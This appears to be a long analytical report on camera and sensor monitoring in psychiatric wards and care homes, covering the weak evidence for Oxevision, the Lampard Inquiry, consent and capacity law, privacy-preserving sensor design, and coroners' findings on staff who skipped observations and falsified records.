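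Reviewers with no stake in the product have reached similar conclusions. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (2024), a systematic review led by Griffiths, found 32 studies of surveillance on mental health wards, including nine on vision-based monitoring. Of the 32, half were of low quality and nine declared a conflict of interest. The reviewers judged the studies too different to combine and found insufficient evidence that the technology improved safety or cut costs.

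The consultancy SQW carried out the regulator's review and reported its findings in March 2024, but CQC did not publish them until August 2025. SQW examined 68 documents, interviewed 11 people, and found limited evidence on self-harm, most of it from a single study with the same 44% figure as Ndebele and colleagues. The published summary gives the 44% as a relative reduction on the wards with cameras and doesn't mention the 22%, so a hospital manager could easily conclude that self-harm on those wards had nearly halved.

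SQW also found some support for the system, including one trust's report of 26% less use of restraint across four psychiatric intensive care units. But some people with experience of the technology suggested that it could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form self-harm took. SQW warned that relying too heavily on the technology could lead to unsafe practices. It also noted that much of the evidence came from organisations that had an interest in these systems or campaigned against them.

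The statisticians Donnelly and Christodoulou completed the most recent and most precise assessment in June 2026. They found low to moderate support for the idea that vision-based monitoring may improve some safety outcomes, but were substantially uncertain how large any effect is and whether the cameras cause it. They found no strong independent evidence that Oxevision improves safety, saves money or is acceptable to patients. About a third of the papers had a conflict of interest at the time of the research. They did not detect any systematic bias in those papers' results, but said there were too few to tell.

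These reviewers mostly assessed cameras as an addition to ordinary care. The evidence for using them in place of visits is even weaker. Nobody has run a randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards, let alone one that removed visits.

### Could anyone run a proper trial?

The maker's barrister, Fiona Scolding, put several defences to the statisticians. She suggested that doctors often rely on observational studies and that companies often pay for research on their own products. Mental health services have fewer beds than general hospitals, which makes large studies difficult. It may also be unethical to withhold something from half the patients in a trial if doctors already know it helps.

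Donnelly accepted much of this, but the ethical argument applies only when there is compelling evidence of benefit, so a company can't use it to explain why that evidence is missing. On industry funding, she said that good trials have safeguards, such as publishing the analysis plan in advance or having someone analyse the data without knowing which group had the product. Christodoulou suggested that the shortage of large mental health studies may be due more to how researchers design them than to the number of patients.

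Consent is a more serious difficulty, because some patients are too unwell to give it. Researchers would also have to consider privacy and involve patients in planning the study. But both statisticians thought a trial was possible. Researchers could randomly choose which wards get the cameras, or install them on every ward in a random order. Even Buckley and colleagues, whose paper favoured the system, had recommended a trial that randomised whole wards.

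A trial of whether cameras can replace visits would need at least three groups: one with the usual visits, one with the usual visits plus cameras, and one with cameras and fewer night visits for patients at low risk. Comparing the first two would show the effect of adding cameras, and comparing the last two would show the effect of cutting visits. Researchers could measure sleep, self-harm, falls and time spent with staff. They couldn't expect to detect an effect on deaths, since Appleby and colleagues' figures imply only about 30 suicides a year on wards across the UK.

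Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, told the inquiry in October 2025 that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents where patients might otherwise have come to serious harm. Hits Radio reports that she also said it had helped prevent falls on a dementia ward and saved staff time on paperwork. The system probably did help some of those patients. But the incident count doesn't include alerts that staff missed, and we don't know how many of the 1,774 a nurse would have found in time on an ordinary round.

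The figures cited against Oxevision are also hard to interpret. According to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026), the inquiry heard that five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. Without knowing how many patients the system monitored, or how ill they were, we can't tell whether five deaths is more or fewer than expected.

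### Did staff use it in place of visits?

The dispute before the Lampard Inquiry is mainly about how staff used Oxevision. The inquiry heard repeatedly that the system should not replace one-to-one observation. Peter Mant, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, argued that staff had nevertheless relied on it in place of visits.

Some of the evidence from staff supports this. Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant in Essex, said that she had used the system to carry out level 2 observations, which are intermittent checks under the most common numbering. Her only training came from another healthcare assistant, and she didn't recall receiving the trust's written procedure. Another witness, Dawn Low, said that the alerts sounded constantly and that she thought staff were ignoring them. A ward where staff used the system in place of visits and also ignored its alerts would have lost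 the visits without gaining the protection of the alerts.

Other witnesses were more positive. Chloe Cawston thought the system was good for monitoring physical health and sleep, though she agreed it should not replace in-person checks. Zoe Bunting thought its benefits were minimal, apart from making it harder for staff to fill in observation records afterwards. That could be valuable given the evidence about false and late records in Essex, but a hospital could get the same benefit by having staff scan a tag at the bedroom door.

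These accounts show that substitution happened, but not how often, because staff who gave evidence to an inquiry into deaths aren't a random sample. Every staff witness also described pressure on staffing, and one said it was sometimes impossible to check all the patients on time. On some nights, the choice may therefore have been between looking at a screen and not checking at all. Looking at the screen would then have been safer, but it would also have hidden the shortage of staff from managers.

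Trusts elsewhere have reached different decisions. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, in the north-east of England, meant to use Oxevision only at night, for vital signs and certain alerts. Its monthly reports for 2024 showed that staff were also using it during the day. The trust told the inquiry that data showing daytime use would not appear now, but it is reviewing the system and may stop using it. Leicestershire's trust decided against Oxevision after a pilot because it found the evidence insufficient and already had other technology that did some of the same work.

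The Tees example shows how cameras and sensors can increasingly replace in-person checks without anyone deciding that they should. A trust approves a narrow use, staff find the screen convenient, and they gradually use the system for more. The usage reports at least made this visible, which few paper-based routines would have done.

Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who advised the inquiry as an expert, had used Oxevision herself. She said it worked only if the ward assigned somebody to carry the portable device and respond to every alert. In her experience it added work rather than saving time, although it gave staff some insight into what happened in bedrooms when they weren't there. If the system needs its own member of staff to be safe, most of the savings predicted in the economic models disappear.

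Archibald recommended that hospitals use the system only with clinical justification and consent, log each person's access, and train staff face to face. She also wanted national standards for the minimum response to an alert, and audits that include the experience of patients and families. The response standard would improve safety the most, because it would specify who has to go to the room and how quickly.

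### The request for interim recommendations

Families' lawyers first asked the inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, in December 2025 to act on Oxevision before her final report. She replied that she would seek more evidence first, but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if necessary. She then refocused the October hearing on observation technology and resuscitation, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that she would make recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients.

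On 20 October, Mant asked Lampard to recommend suspending Oxevision in psychiatric wards across England. Brenda Campbell, representing other families, asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and wards, partly because of privacy. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, had called in September for all use to stop immediately (*the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*, 2026). Lampard had not yet decided on the requests when Stop Oxevision published a statement supporting them on 21 October. The group also described evidence that NHS England had referred ten trusts to the regulator after the campaigners reviewed how trusts were using the system.

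The case for suspending Oxevision is that its evidence of benefit is too weak for a system that intrudes on patients in their bedrooms. That case doesn't require proof that the cameras cause deaths. But on a ward where staff have come to depend on the screen, switching it off could leave patients with neither the camera nor the visits they used to get. Any trust that stops using the system should therefore restore the visits first and make sure it has enough staff to carry them out.

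### Night sensors in care homes

Replacing in-person checks with cameras or sensors is easier to defend in a care home, where night checks are usually meant to find somebody who has fallen or become ill, and few residents are trying to avoid the staff. Homes can also use radar or other sensors that don't take a picture. An acoustic monitor alerts staff when the sound in a room passes a threshold, and a pressure mat detects when somebody has left the bed.

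The strongest independent evidence comes from hospital trials of bed alarms, which found no clear reduction in falls. Shorr and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 16 units of an American hospital either to a programme that encouraged staff to use bed alarms or to usual care. The programme greatly increased alarm use, but among more than 27,000 patients there was no significant difference in falls or injuries. Sahota and colleagues (2014) tested bed and chair sensors with 1,839 older patients in England. Patients with sensors had 8.7 bedside falls per 1,000 days in hospital, compared with 9.8 for those without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are consistent with anything from about a third fewer falls to a fifth more.

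The likely explanation is that someone who is unsteady may fall within seconds of standing up, and a nurse at the other end of the corridor can't get there in time. The trials added sensors to ordinary care without removing any checks, so they can't show whether sensors can safely replace them.

A sensor may be much better at shortening the time a resident spends on the floor. Suppose residents who fall can't get up, and are equally likely to fall at any time in an eight-hour night. A sensor detects 90% of falls, and staff then arrive within five minutes. If it misses a fall, the resident has to wait for the next visit.

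| Arrangement | Average time on the floor | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly visits, no sensor | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Visits every three hours, no sensor | 90 minutes | 3 hours |
| Visits every three hours, with a sensor | About 14 minutes | 3 hours |
| One visit at the end of the night, with a sensor | About 29 minutes | 8 hours |

With these figures, a home could visit every three hours instead of every hour and still find most fallen residents sooner. At three-hourly visits, the sensor would have to detect about 71% of falls for the average wait to match that of hourly visits. With no visits until morning, the average wait would be nearly the same as with hourly visits, but one in ten residents who fell would wait four hours on average. Homes therefore have good reason to keep a few visits however well the sensor performs, and to look at the longest waits as well as the average.

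The five-minute response is the assumption most likely to fail. A home that cuts its night staff because it has bought sensors may need 20 minutes to answer an alarm, especially if two residents need help at once. The type of sensor also matters, because an acoustic monitor could miss a resident who slides quietly to the floor or is too weak to call out, whereas a bed sensor would probably detect that the bed was empty.

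Care staff don't always visit less often when they get surveillance technology. Niemeijer and colleagues (2014) observed staff in two Dutch facilities, one for people with dementia and one for people with intellectual disabilities. Staff still made their rounds, and some turned devices off because there were too many alarms. Residents were therefore monitored more but didn't get quieter nights. Staff may have continued the rounds out of habit or because they rightly distrusted the equipment, and a manager would need to know which before telling them to stop.

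Swedish municipalities offer older people living at home a more deliberate substitute for night visits. A staff member looks in briefly by camera at agreed times. If the person isn't in bed, the staff member checks again a little later and sends somebody if necessary. Because a human does the checking, it doesn't depend on software recognising a fall. The person also doesn't have to hear a key in the door at 3 a.m. But the checks are as far apart as the visits were, and staff who would already have been in the room during a visit now have to drive there to help.

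## When do privacy and consent require less monitoring?

### What monitored people say

Older people who live with sensors mostly accept them, but many have reservations. Boise and colleagues (2013) surveyed 119 older Americans who had agreed to unobtrusive monitoring of their homes and computer use. More than 72% accepted the monitoring and were willing to share the results with a doctor or relatives. However, 60% had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns had grown after a year. The survey probably missed the people who dislike monitoring most, because everyone in it had volunteered for a monitoring study.

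Relatives tend to be keener on monitoring than the person they want to protect. Berridge and Wetle (2020) interviewed older mothers and their adult children about sensors, cameras and location tracking. The children liked each technology more than their mothers did, underestimated how well their mothers understood it, and were confident they could talk their mothers into using it. A company that lets the son or daughter choose the settings may therefore follow the wrong person's wishes. Care staff have concerns too. Berridge, Halpern and Levy (2019) surveyed 273 American nursing and assisted living homes about cameras in residents' rooms, and staff named the loss of privacy and dignity among the drawbacks.

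For psychiatric patients, the most useful figures come from the two Coventry wards with Oxevision, because patients there were deciding about a real camera in their own room. About a third of the women and a quarter of the men did not consent, and some of those who agreed may have done so because they feared that refusing would count against them. Wilkinson (2026), in *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, reports that some patients elsewhere were so frightened of being watched that they slept in the bathroom or the corridor. Patients sleep badly in a corridor, and the camera in their room cannot protect them there.

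Being watched by a person can also be distressing, depending on what the person does. Cardell and Pitula (1999) interviewed 20 inpatients who had been under constant observation because of suicide risk. Patients were upset when the observer ignored them or they had no privacy, but they were comforted when the observer was friendly and talked to them, a comfort that a sensor can't provide.

Whether monitoring is acceptable depends on the room as well as the device. *Guidance on the Use of CCTV in Residential Care Settings* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, treats bedrooms and bathrooms as among the most private spaces and sets an "extremely high" threshold for putting cameras there. It also advises against cameras in changing areas and therapy or treatment rooms.

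### Two duties in English law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to private life. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people in the UK enforce this right against public bodies such as NHS trusts, and against care homes when a council arranges or pays for the resident's care. Monitoring someone in their bedroom interferes with their private life, so it needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. It must also be proportionate, so a trust shouldn't use a camera if something less intrusive would work as well.

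Article 2 protects life. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities breach it if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and fail to take reasonable steps within their powers. The UK Supreme Court applied this duty to a voluntary psychiatric patient in *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012). Melanie Rabone, who was 24, died by suicide after her hospital agreed to let her go home for two days. Experts put the risk at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% by the third, and the court held that this risk was real and immediate.

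A 5% risk is many times the risk for an average inpatient, though it may sound low for a legal duty of this kind. The duty concerns a particular person who staff know, or should know, is at risk, so it can't justify leaving a camera on for everyone on a ward.

A hospital does not have to do everything possible to prevent a death. *Fernandes de Oliveira v Portugal* (2019) concerned a voluntary patient who died after leaving a psychiatric hospital that gave patients considerable freedom to move around. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the duty to protect his life, and accepted that hospitals have to respect patients' freedom while keeping them safe.

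Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff must assume that an adult can make a decision unless they establish otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if a problem with their mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it for long enough, weighing it up or communicating a choice. An unwise choice isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity. If the person does lack capacity, others decide in the person's best interests and must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose in a less restrictive way. This requirement is a legal form of the least restrictive principle, which says that care should limit freedom and privacy no more than safety requires.

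### A patient who says no

Suppose Ruth, 72, is a voluntary patient on a psychiatric ward with severe depression. She has talked about suicide, and the team thinks the danger is serious. Staff check on her at varied intervals through the night, and they want to add a bedroom sensor that would alert them between checks. Ruth refuses because she can't sleep when she knows something is tracking her.

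The team first considers whether Ruth can make this decision. She can explain what the sensor does and that staff might reach her later without it. Her reason, sleep, is an ordinary one, and she has given it consistently, so the team concludes that she has capacity. If her only reason were that it didn't matter whether anyone found her, the team would have to ask whether depression was stopping her from weighing the danger.

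Her right to private life is now a reason to leave the sensor off. The team knows about the danger, so its duty to protect her life is a reason to monitor her more closely. But that duty only requires reasonable steps, which don't have to include this particular device. The evidence that bedroom cameras and sensors prevent self-harm is weak, and the ward can already protect her better by keeping her within a nurse's sight.

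A nurse in the doorway may be more intrusive than the sensor, and Ruth might prefer the sensor if she knew the nurse was the alternative. Staff should therefore explain both options before she decides. They must not use the nurse as a threat, because agreement under pressure isn't proper consent.

If Ruth refuses both and wants to leave, doctors and other professionals may still be able to detain her under the Mental Health Act. The Act allows them to detain someone who meets its criteria even if that person has the capacity to make their own decisions. Her refusal of the sensor would still matter after detention, but staff would have more power to keep her under observation.

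For a patient at low risk, the duty to take special steps to protect life wouldn't arise, and the AI caretaker should normally respect the patient's refusal of monitoring.

### When capacity comes and goes

Suppose Ruth develops an infection that makes her delirious in the evenings. At ten in the morning she is lucid and still refuses the sensor. At nine at night she doesn't know where she is, can't follow an explanation, and keeps trying to get out of bed. She is now also at risk of falling.

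NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (February 2025) tells staff to assess capacity at the time of the decision and again if the patient's condition changes. If a patient lacks capacity, staff should look for someone with legal authority to decide, such as an attorney the patient appointed for health and welfare. If no one has that authority, staff make a best-interests decision with the family, carers or an advocate. Once the patient regains capacity, staff need the patient's consent to continue.

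If staff applied these rules mechanically, they could ask Ruth every morning and be refused, then switch the sensor on every evening once she was too confused to object. The Mental Capacity Act guards against this by requiring anyone deciding for her to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, whether the decision can wait until then, and what she wanted when she could decide for herself.

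It is better to ask her at ten in the morning about the coming night. She might accept a sensor for the hours when she is confused, because the danger has changed, or she might prefer somebody to sit with her. Her answer may not be legally binding, since formal advance decisions cover refusals of medical treatment and a sensor may not count as treatment. But it is strong evidence of what she wants, and staff would need a good reason to go against it.

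Staff might not have that answer on the first night, when the delirium came on suddenly and nobody was free to sit with her. Switching the sensor on until morning could then be in her best interests. They should record why they did it, switch it off when she recovers, and tell her what happened.

If software keeps the last setting somebody entered, one night's exception becomes permanent. An override for a patient who lacks capacity should therefore expire after a set time unless a member of staff renews it. The software shouldn't infer from restless movement that Ruth has lost capacity, because someone in pain or with a full bladder might move the same way.

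### What regulators now expect

NHS England's eight principles cover human rights, consent and capacity, equal access, designing services with patients, therapeutic care, safety planning, evidence, and treatment outcomes. Under them, hospitals must decide whether to use a technology for each patient individually, rather than apply it to everyone on a ward. They should not use technology specifically meant to reduce the time staff spend with patients, or treat technology as a solution to low staffing. If a technology frees up staff time, hospitals should check that patients get more meaningful contact.

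Staff also have to write down why they are using the technology, how the patient's data will be used, when they will review the technology's use and how the patient can withdraw consent. The patient gets a copy, so Ruth could see that her sensor was due for review the next morning.

The Care Quality Commission's brief guide *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* (August 2025) sets out what the regulator's inspectors look for. They expect an individual care plan or risk assessment, trained staff, and clear signs that the system is in use. They treat covert surveillance and using the technology to cut staff numbers as unacceptable.

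The two documents differ on detained patients. NHS England wants staff to seek consent from every patient who has capacity. The regulator's guide mentions consent or a best-interests assessment for other patients, but for detained patients the regulator asks providers to follow the Mental Health Act's code of practice and consider the patient's views. A ward that left a sensor on despite a detained patient's objection might therefore satisfy an inspector but not NHS England.

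NSUN criticised the principles as vague and as a weak appeal that doesn't oblige trusts to act. That criticism is fair, but the human rights and data protection laws behind the principles are binding. These laws are hard to enforce in practice, since a patient who is already unwell may have to complain or go to court. The charity Rethink Mental Illness called in February 2025 for trusts to pause Oxevision until they could show they were following the principles. The Royal College of Psychiatrists opposed blanket use but thought digital monitoring could have a positive role.

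Irish Examiner's *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (2026) describes a stricter inspection regime for Ireland's mental health centres. A new code from the country's Mental Health Commission takes effect on 1 January 2027, and inspectors will check whether centres comply. Centres will have to assess the effects of monitoring technology before they introduce it, review whatever they already use, and declare which bedrooms and bathrooms have cameras, and why. The code covers wearable devices and AI cameras that flag unusual activity.

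Ireland's Data Protection Commission, by contrast, considers consent generally unsuitable as the legal basis for collecting residents' data, because people who depend on a home for their care can't easily refuse. Its guidance, which also applies to nursing homes and disability services, instead requires the home to show that it has a real and specific problem it can't reasonably solve by less intrusive means, such as more staff, different care or an alarm.

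This is compatible with the English emphasis on consent, which mainly concerns whether a patient agrees to a form of care. But signed consent gives little protection if the resident had no real choice, so the Irish test is a better place to start. A home should first show that it needs the sensor and then ask the resident for consent. If it doesn't ask, the resident has no say, even though the home may have a good reason for monitoring.

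In its guidance, the Irish regulator takes the view that data protection law doesn't apply to a camera that shows live pictures without recording them, because the camera doesn't process personal data. This leaves a surprising gap, since the law would cover a sensor that stores a resident's breathing rate but might not cover a live picture of the same resident undressing. Human rights law could still apply to the live camera, and so could the new code if the camera was in a mental health centre.

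### Miss B and the switch to opting in

The patient known as Miss B entered a psychiatric ward run by the Essex trust in 2021. According to Wilkinson, she found it distressing to feel constantly watched and said the camera made her more unwell. Staff gave her contradictory answers about whether it was recording her. She said nobody had asked for her consent, and staff refused her request to turn it off.

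The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, partly upheld her complaint in spring 2026. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) reports that the ombudsman found the trust had failed to seek her consent, explain the system adequately, turn the camera off when she asked, or keep proper records of how staff used it in her care. The ombudsman told the trust to pay her £925, and the trust apologised.

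Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* quotes another patient, Ellie, who protested against the camera and was told she had "no choice". The trust admitted to the Lampard Inquiry that staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent".

After the ruling, the trust carried out a rapid review and chose to keep the system with immediate controls rather than pause it. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) describes the new policy, under which the system stays off unless the patient gives informed consent. NHS England also told every mental health trust to review its use of such systems.

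Other trusts have made quite different choices. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) describes four of them. In the table, "place of safety" means the hospital rooms where police bring people in a mental health crisis.

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | What happens about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees, but the team can override a patient who lacks capacity if this is in the patient's best interests |
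| North East London | Seclusion rooms and places of safety, after ending most other use | On by default in these rooms; in bedrooms, patients had to opt in |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only | No standard process for seeking consent, and a patient can't opt out unless clinicians agree |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | Staff did not seek consent when it was in use |

Patients have the least say in seclusion rooms, where staff keep someone apart from other patients. East London says these patients are often too unwell or distressed for a meaningful discussion, and that waiting for consent could delay checks. That may justify switching a sensor on in an emergency, but it doesn't explain why there is no standard process for asking again once the patient is calmer.

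North East London's experience is also a warning for Essex. The North East London trust already had an opt-in policy when it reviewed the system in July 2025, yet it found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The review recommended ending its use in all bedrooms. An opt-in rule is clearly better than assuming consent, but patients may still feel pressure to agree when the nurse asking them also decides when they can leave the ward.

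Rachel Harger, a solicitor representing Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that consent is "not a cure-all", because patients can meaningfully consent only to something clinically justified. Oxevision's maker replied that unmonitored bedrooms expose vulnerable patients to severe and immediate risks. But its head of patient safety has accepted that filming a patient around the clock could be a very significant invasion of privacy.

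### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske introduced the phrase "dignity of risk" in 1972, writing about people with intellectual disabilities. He argued that overprotection can deny people the ordinary experiences that make their lives their own. Taking a bus alone might be dangerous for some of them, but never being allowed to try also harms them.

The argument applies naturally to monitoring. Steven Blum's friend, who wanted the right to fall down, made much the same case. Other adults are allowed to climb mountains or live alone at 90, and most of us don't think their relatives should be able to stop them. It isn't obvious that people who need help with washing should have less freedom to take risks.

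Based on the earlier care home figures, a resident who refuses the sensor and is visited every three hours would spend an average of about an hour and a quarter longer on the floor each time she falls and can't get up. Many people would find her refusal reasonable if she falls once a year. Her family will probably disagree if she falls every week, but she may still be entitled to refuse.

Melanie Rabone's case is a strong counterargument. She wanted to go home, and her doctor agreed. Her parents had warned the hospital about her condition, and after her death they took the case to the Supreme Court, which held that letting her go had breached the duty to protect her life. Someone in a suicidal crisis may want freedom for only a few days and might later be grateful that staff refused.

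In England, safeguarding bodies, which protect adults at risk of abuse or neglect, formally review cases where someone with care needs dies or suffers serious harm and agencies might have worked together better. Preston-Shoot and colleagues (2020) analysed 231 of these reviews. A recurring criticism was that professionals accepted a person's refusal of help as a lifestyle choice without properly checking their capacity or finding out why they refused. An old man may turn down a sensor because he values his privacy, or because his son, who is taking his money, doesn't want anyone to know who visits.

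Not all bereaved families want more surveillance. The Essex families who want Oxevision suspended object that staff relied on it instead of visiting patients. A hospital would not address their objection by switching off the camera to protect a patient's privacy and then leaving the patient alone all night.

The argument for dignity of risk is therefore convincing when a person has made a settled choice to accept the risk of something they don't want, such as a fall. It is much weaker when the danger is suicide and the choice is shaped by an illness that may soon pass. It does not justify a provider reducing monitoring to save money and calling the result independence. A simple test of the provider's motive is whether it would pay for more monitoring if the resident asked for it.

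### Collecting less without leaving someone unprotected

Some conflicts disappear if the sensor collects less. With on-device processing, a chip inside the sensor turns the raw signal into a simple description, such as "in bed" or "on the floor", and deletes the signal within seconds. Only the description leaves the room, so staff have no video to misuse and companies have none to reuse. This would address many of the worries about data held by Oxevision's maker, which the UK's data protection regulator is investigating.

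The drawback is that nobody can check for mistakes later. If the chip labels a resident on the floor as "in bed", no signal remains to show the mistake. A home could ask residents to let it store a small random sample of signals, which would reveal some of these errors, or compare the sensor's descriptions with what staff find on their visits.

Demiris and colleagues (2009) found that reducing video to silhouettes, which hide a person's face and body but preserve their position, eased older people's privacy concerns. The Care Quality Commission describes radar systems in development that show only a stick figure or a dot. A stick figure might show staff that somebody is lying on the floor. With a dot, staff would know only where the person is and would have to visit more often to find out what had happened.

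Even a dot can show that a resident goes to the toilet five times a night, and two dots can show that she isn't sleeping alone. She also can't tell by looking at a box on the wall whether it is sending a dot or a film. Miss B was distressed partly because she didn't know what the camera was doing, and better software alone wouldn't have solved that. A physical shutter and a light that shows when the sensor is working would help more.

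A time-limited off switch lets the person control when monitoring happens. Suppose a resident can press a button to pause her sensor for 30 minutes while she dresses or talks to a friend. Staff can see that the sensor is paused and when it will resume, but not why she paused it. A chime warns her two minutes before it restarts, and she can press the button again if she needs longer.

If she uses the 30-minute pause twice a day, the sensor is off for one hour in 24. If a collapse must be detected within five minutes and the sensor is otherwise perfect, about 3.5% of collapses at random times would be detected too late. A resident who collapsed during a pause would wait at most 30 minutes for the sensor to come back on. With an ordinary switch, she might turn the sensor off at eight in the evening, forget to turn it back on, collapse, and lie on the floor until a carer arrived at eight the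 next morning.

Pausing the sensor works only if it can recognise someone who is already on the floor when it restarts. A device that detects the movement of falling would treat a still room as normal. After each pause, it should check for a sign that the resident is well, such as movement or a reply to a spoken question, and alert staff if there is none.

The pause is unsuitable for someone in immediate danger of suicide unless a staff member stays with them while the sensor is off. It is also suitable only for people who have agreed to monitoring. Ruth refused the sensor altogether, so using a switch that turned it back on every 30 minutes would repeatedly go against her decision.

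## What goes wrong when human watchers or AI agents skip checks?

A check that a watcher skips without anyone else knowing is more dangerous than a resident's pause of her own sensor, because staff can see the pause and know when it will end. Coroners and inspectors keep finding these hidden gaps. Their reports are the best evidence on how this happens, because they compare what staff wrote with camera footage and sworn testimony.

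### Jeffrey Epstein

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges, died by suicide in a federal jail in New York on 10 August 2019. The US Justice Department's inspector general's office investigated the staff responsible for him (DOJ OIG, 2023).

The jail had put Epstein on suicide watch after an incident on 23 July. Its psychology department then decided that he needed a suitable cellmate. On 9 August the jail transferred his cellmate. Staff knew Epstein was now alone but did not find him another cellmate.

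Other safeguards should have made up for the missing cellmate. Staff in Epstein's unit had to make a round every 30 minutes and count the prisoners at set times. They made none of the required counts after 4 p.m. and no rounds after about 10:40 p.m., but filled in the paperwork as if they had. Epstein was alone and unmonitored until about 6:30 a.m., long enough for 15 rounds. Nearly all the unit's cameras had stopped recording in late July, though they still sent live pictures to monitoring stations, so investigators had little footage.

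It was acceptable to watch Epstein less closely than on suicide watch partly because he had a cellmate. When the cellmate left, nobody reconsidered the decision, so the reduced monitoring continued even though part of the reason for it was gone. The rounds and counts were also less independent than they looked, because staff in one unit were responsible for both. The false paperwork presumably satisfied anyone who looked at it.

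DOJ OIG found that other employees had falsified records on earlier dates, and it described staff shortages and widespread disregard of policy as long-standing problems. Prosecutors charged two employees with falsifying records, then dropped the charges after both complied with an agreement. DOJ OIG found nothing to contradict the FBI's conclusion that the death was not the result of a crime.

### Elise Sebastian

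Elise Sebastian died in April 2021, aged 16, after two days in a general hospital. She had been a patient at the St Aubyn Centre, a mental health unit in Colchester run by the Essex trust. A jury found that neglect contributed to her death and that poorly conducted observations and false records were among its probable causes. In *Elise Sebastian*, the coroner (Hayes, 2026) described how the failures built up.

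Elise's observation level required staff to keep her constantly in sight while she was in her bedroom. The ward did not have enough staff for the observations its doctors had ordered. The one staff member assigned to observations had to make about 66 checks an hour, which left less than 55 seconds for each, including walking and writing. Managers knew this because the ward manager had told them.

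On 17 April, staff recorded six checks at ten-minute intervals from 17:30 to 18:20, all placing Elise in the communal area. But she had gone into her bedroom alone at about 18:10, according to timings from the ward's Oxevision camera system, and no one was watching her there.

Oxevision was on trial at the unit, and poor Wi-Fi kept it from working properly. The trust's project board told wards to have someone watch the fixed screen in the office until the connection was repaired, but nobody on Elise's ward did. The board had also asked for an incident report whenever the Wi-Fi failed. It received none and did not ask why, even though it knew about the fault.

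A muted alarm may have played a part, but this is less certain than news reports suggest. BBC's *Neglect at unit led to teenager's death* says the inquest heard that an alert system had been muted, and EconoTimes repeats a similar report from the Lampard Inquiry. Hayes describes the evidence as disputed, including whether staff could mute the office screen or turn down its volume at all. The inquest did establish that a doctor had turned the volume down on another occasion.

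The trust's own investigation missed the false entries, even though the camera timings were available. The entries came to light through the inquest, which ended four years after Elise's death.

In its reply to the coroner, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (2026) accepted that staff had falsified the entries and called the lack of constant observation a serious failure. It also said that missed observations are often due to human error. That is a poor explanation when one person had 66 checks to make in an hour, because anybody would have missed some. A change the trust made in 2021 better addresses the real problem, which is workload, by limiting each staff member to three patients on intermittent observation, or 18 checks an hour at ten-minute intervals.

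Some of the trust's other changes are weaker. For example, administrators look through the observation records for gaps and follow them up with the staff member responsible. This finds missing entries but not false ones. To find those, the trust would have to compare a sample of entries with camera or door records, which is how the inquest found the false entries in this case.

### Records filled in afterwards

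Staff outside the Essex trust have also made false entries. Mahamoud Ali, 40, had fallen twice in the street before a London psychiatric ward admitted him in August 2020 and put him on 15-minute checks. At about 17:40 the next day, a nurse saw that the entries for 17:00, 17:15 and 17:30 were blank. According to *Mahamoud Ali* (Naqshbandi, 2024), she filled them in and wrote that he was asleep. At around 18:00 staff found him unresponsive with a severe brain injury, and he died five days later. The jury concluded that his death was an accident.

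The false entries hid three missed checks. They would also have given anyone who read the chart at 17:45 less reason to go in, because that person would have believed a nurse had just seen Ali sleeping.

False times on a chart can matter even when the number of checks is right. In January 2025, a support worker on another London ward recorded looking in on Najib Naagi at 4:30, 5:30 and 6:30 a.m. CCTV showed that she actually did so at 4:48, 6:18 and 6:36. The trust's solicitor told the inquest that the number of checks was correct. But the chart showed hourly checks, while the longest real gap was 90 minutes. In *Najib Naagi*, the coroner (Hassell, 2026) rejected the solicitor's argument and noted that one wrong entry casts doubt on all the others, including those for other patients.

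Ward managers at Northgate Hospital in Great Yarmouth encouraged and expected staff to complete observation records afterwards, sometimes days later. Lake (2022) describes this in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths*, after investigating the death of Eliot Harris, 48, in April 2020. BBC's *Northgate Hospital* reports a police statement that CCTV contradicted 19 log entries, and evidence that falsifying the logs was "standard procedure".

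Naagi died of natural causes, and Lake concluded that the failures in observation had not contributed to Harris's death. Investigators examined those nights because a patient had died, and they found false entries that had nothing to do with the death. This suggests that false entries were fairly common on those wards. The two cases don't give us a national rate, because coroners have no reason to publish reports about wards whose records were accurate.

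False records are also hard to eliminate. Ali's trust identified 11 later deaths where staff may have recorded checks they had not made. Most of these deaths occurred before a project to improve observations began in autumn 2022. But in October 2023 the trust told staff that falsification had increased despite the project. Part of the increase may be due to closer scrutiny.

### When each watcher relies on another

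Morgan-Rose Hart, 18, died in July 2022, three weeks after moving to an adult ward in Harlow that the Essex trust also ran. INQUEST (2023), a charity that supports bereaved families, says staff reduced her observations from constant to hourly during those weeks and did not tell her mother.

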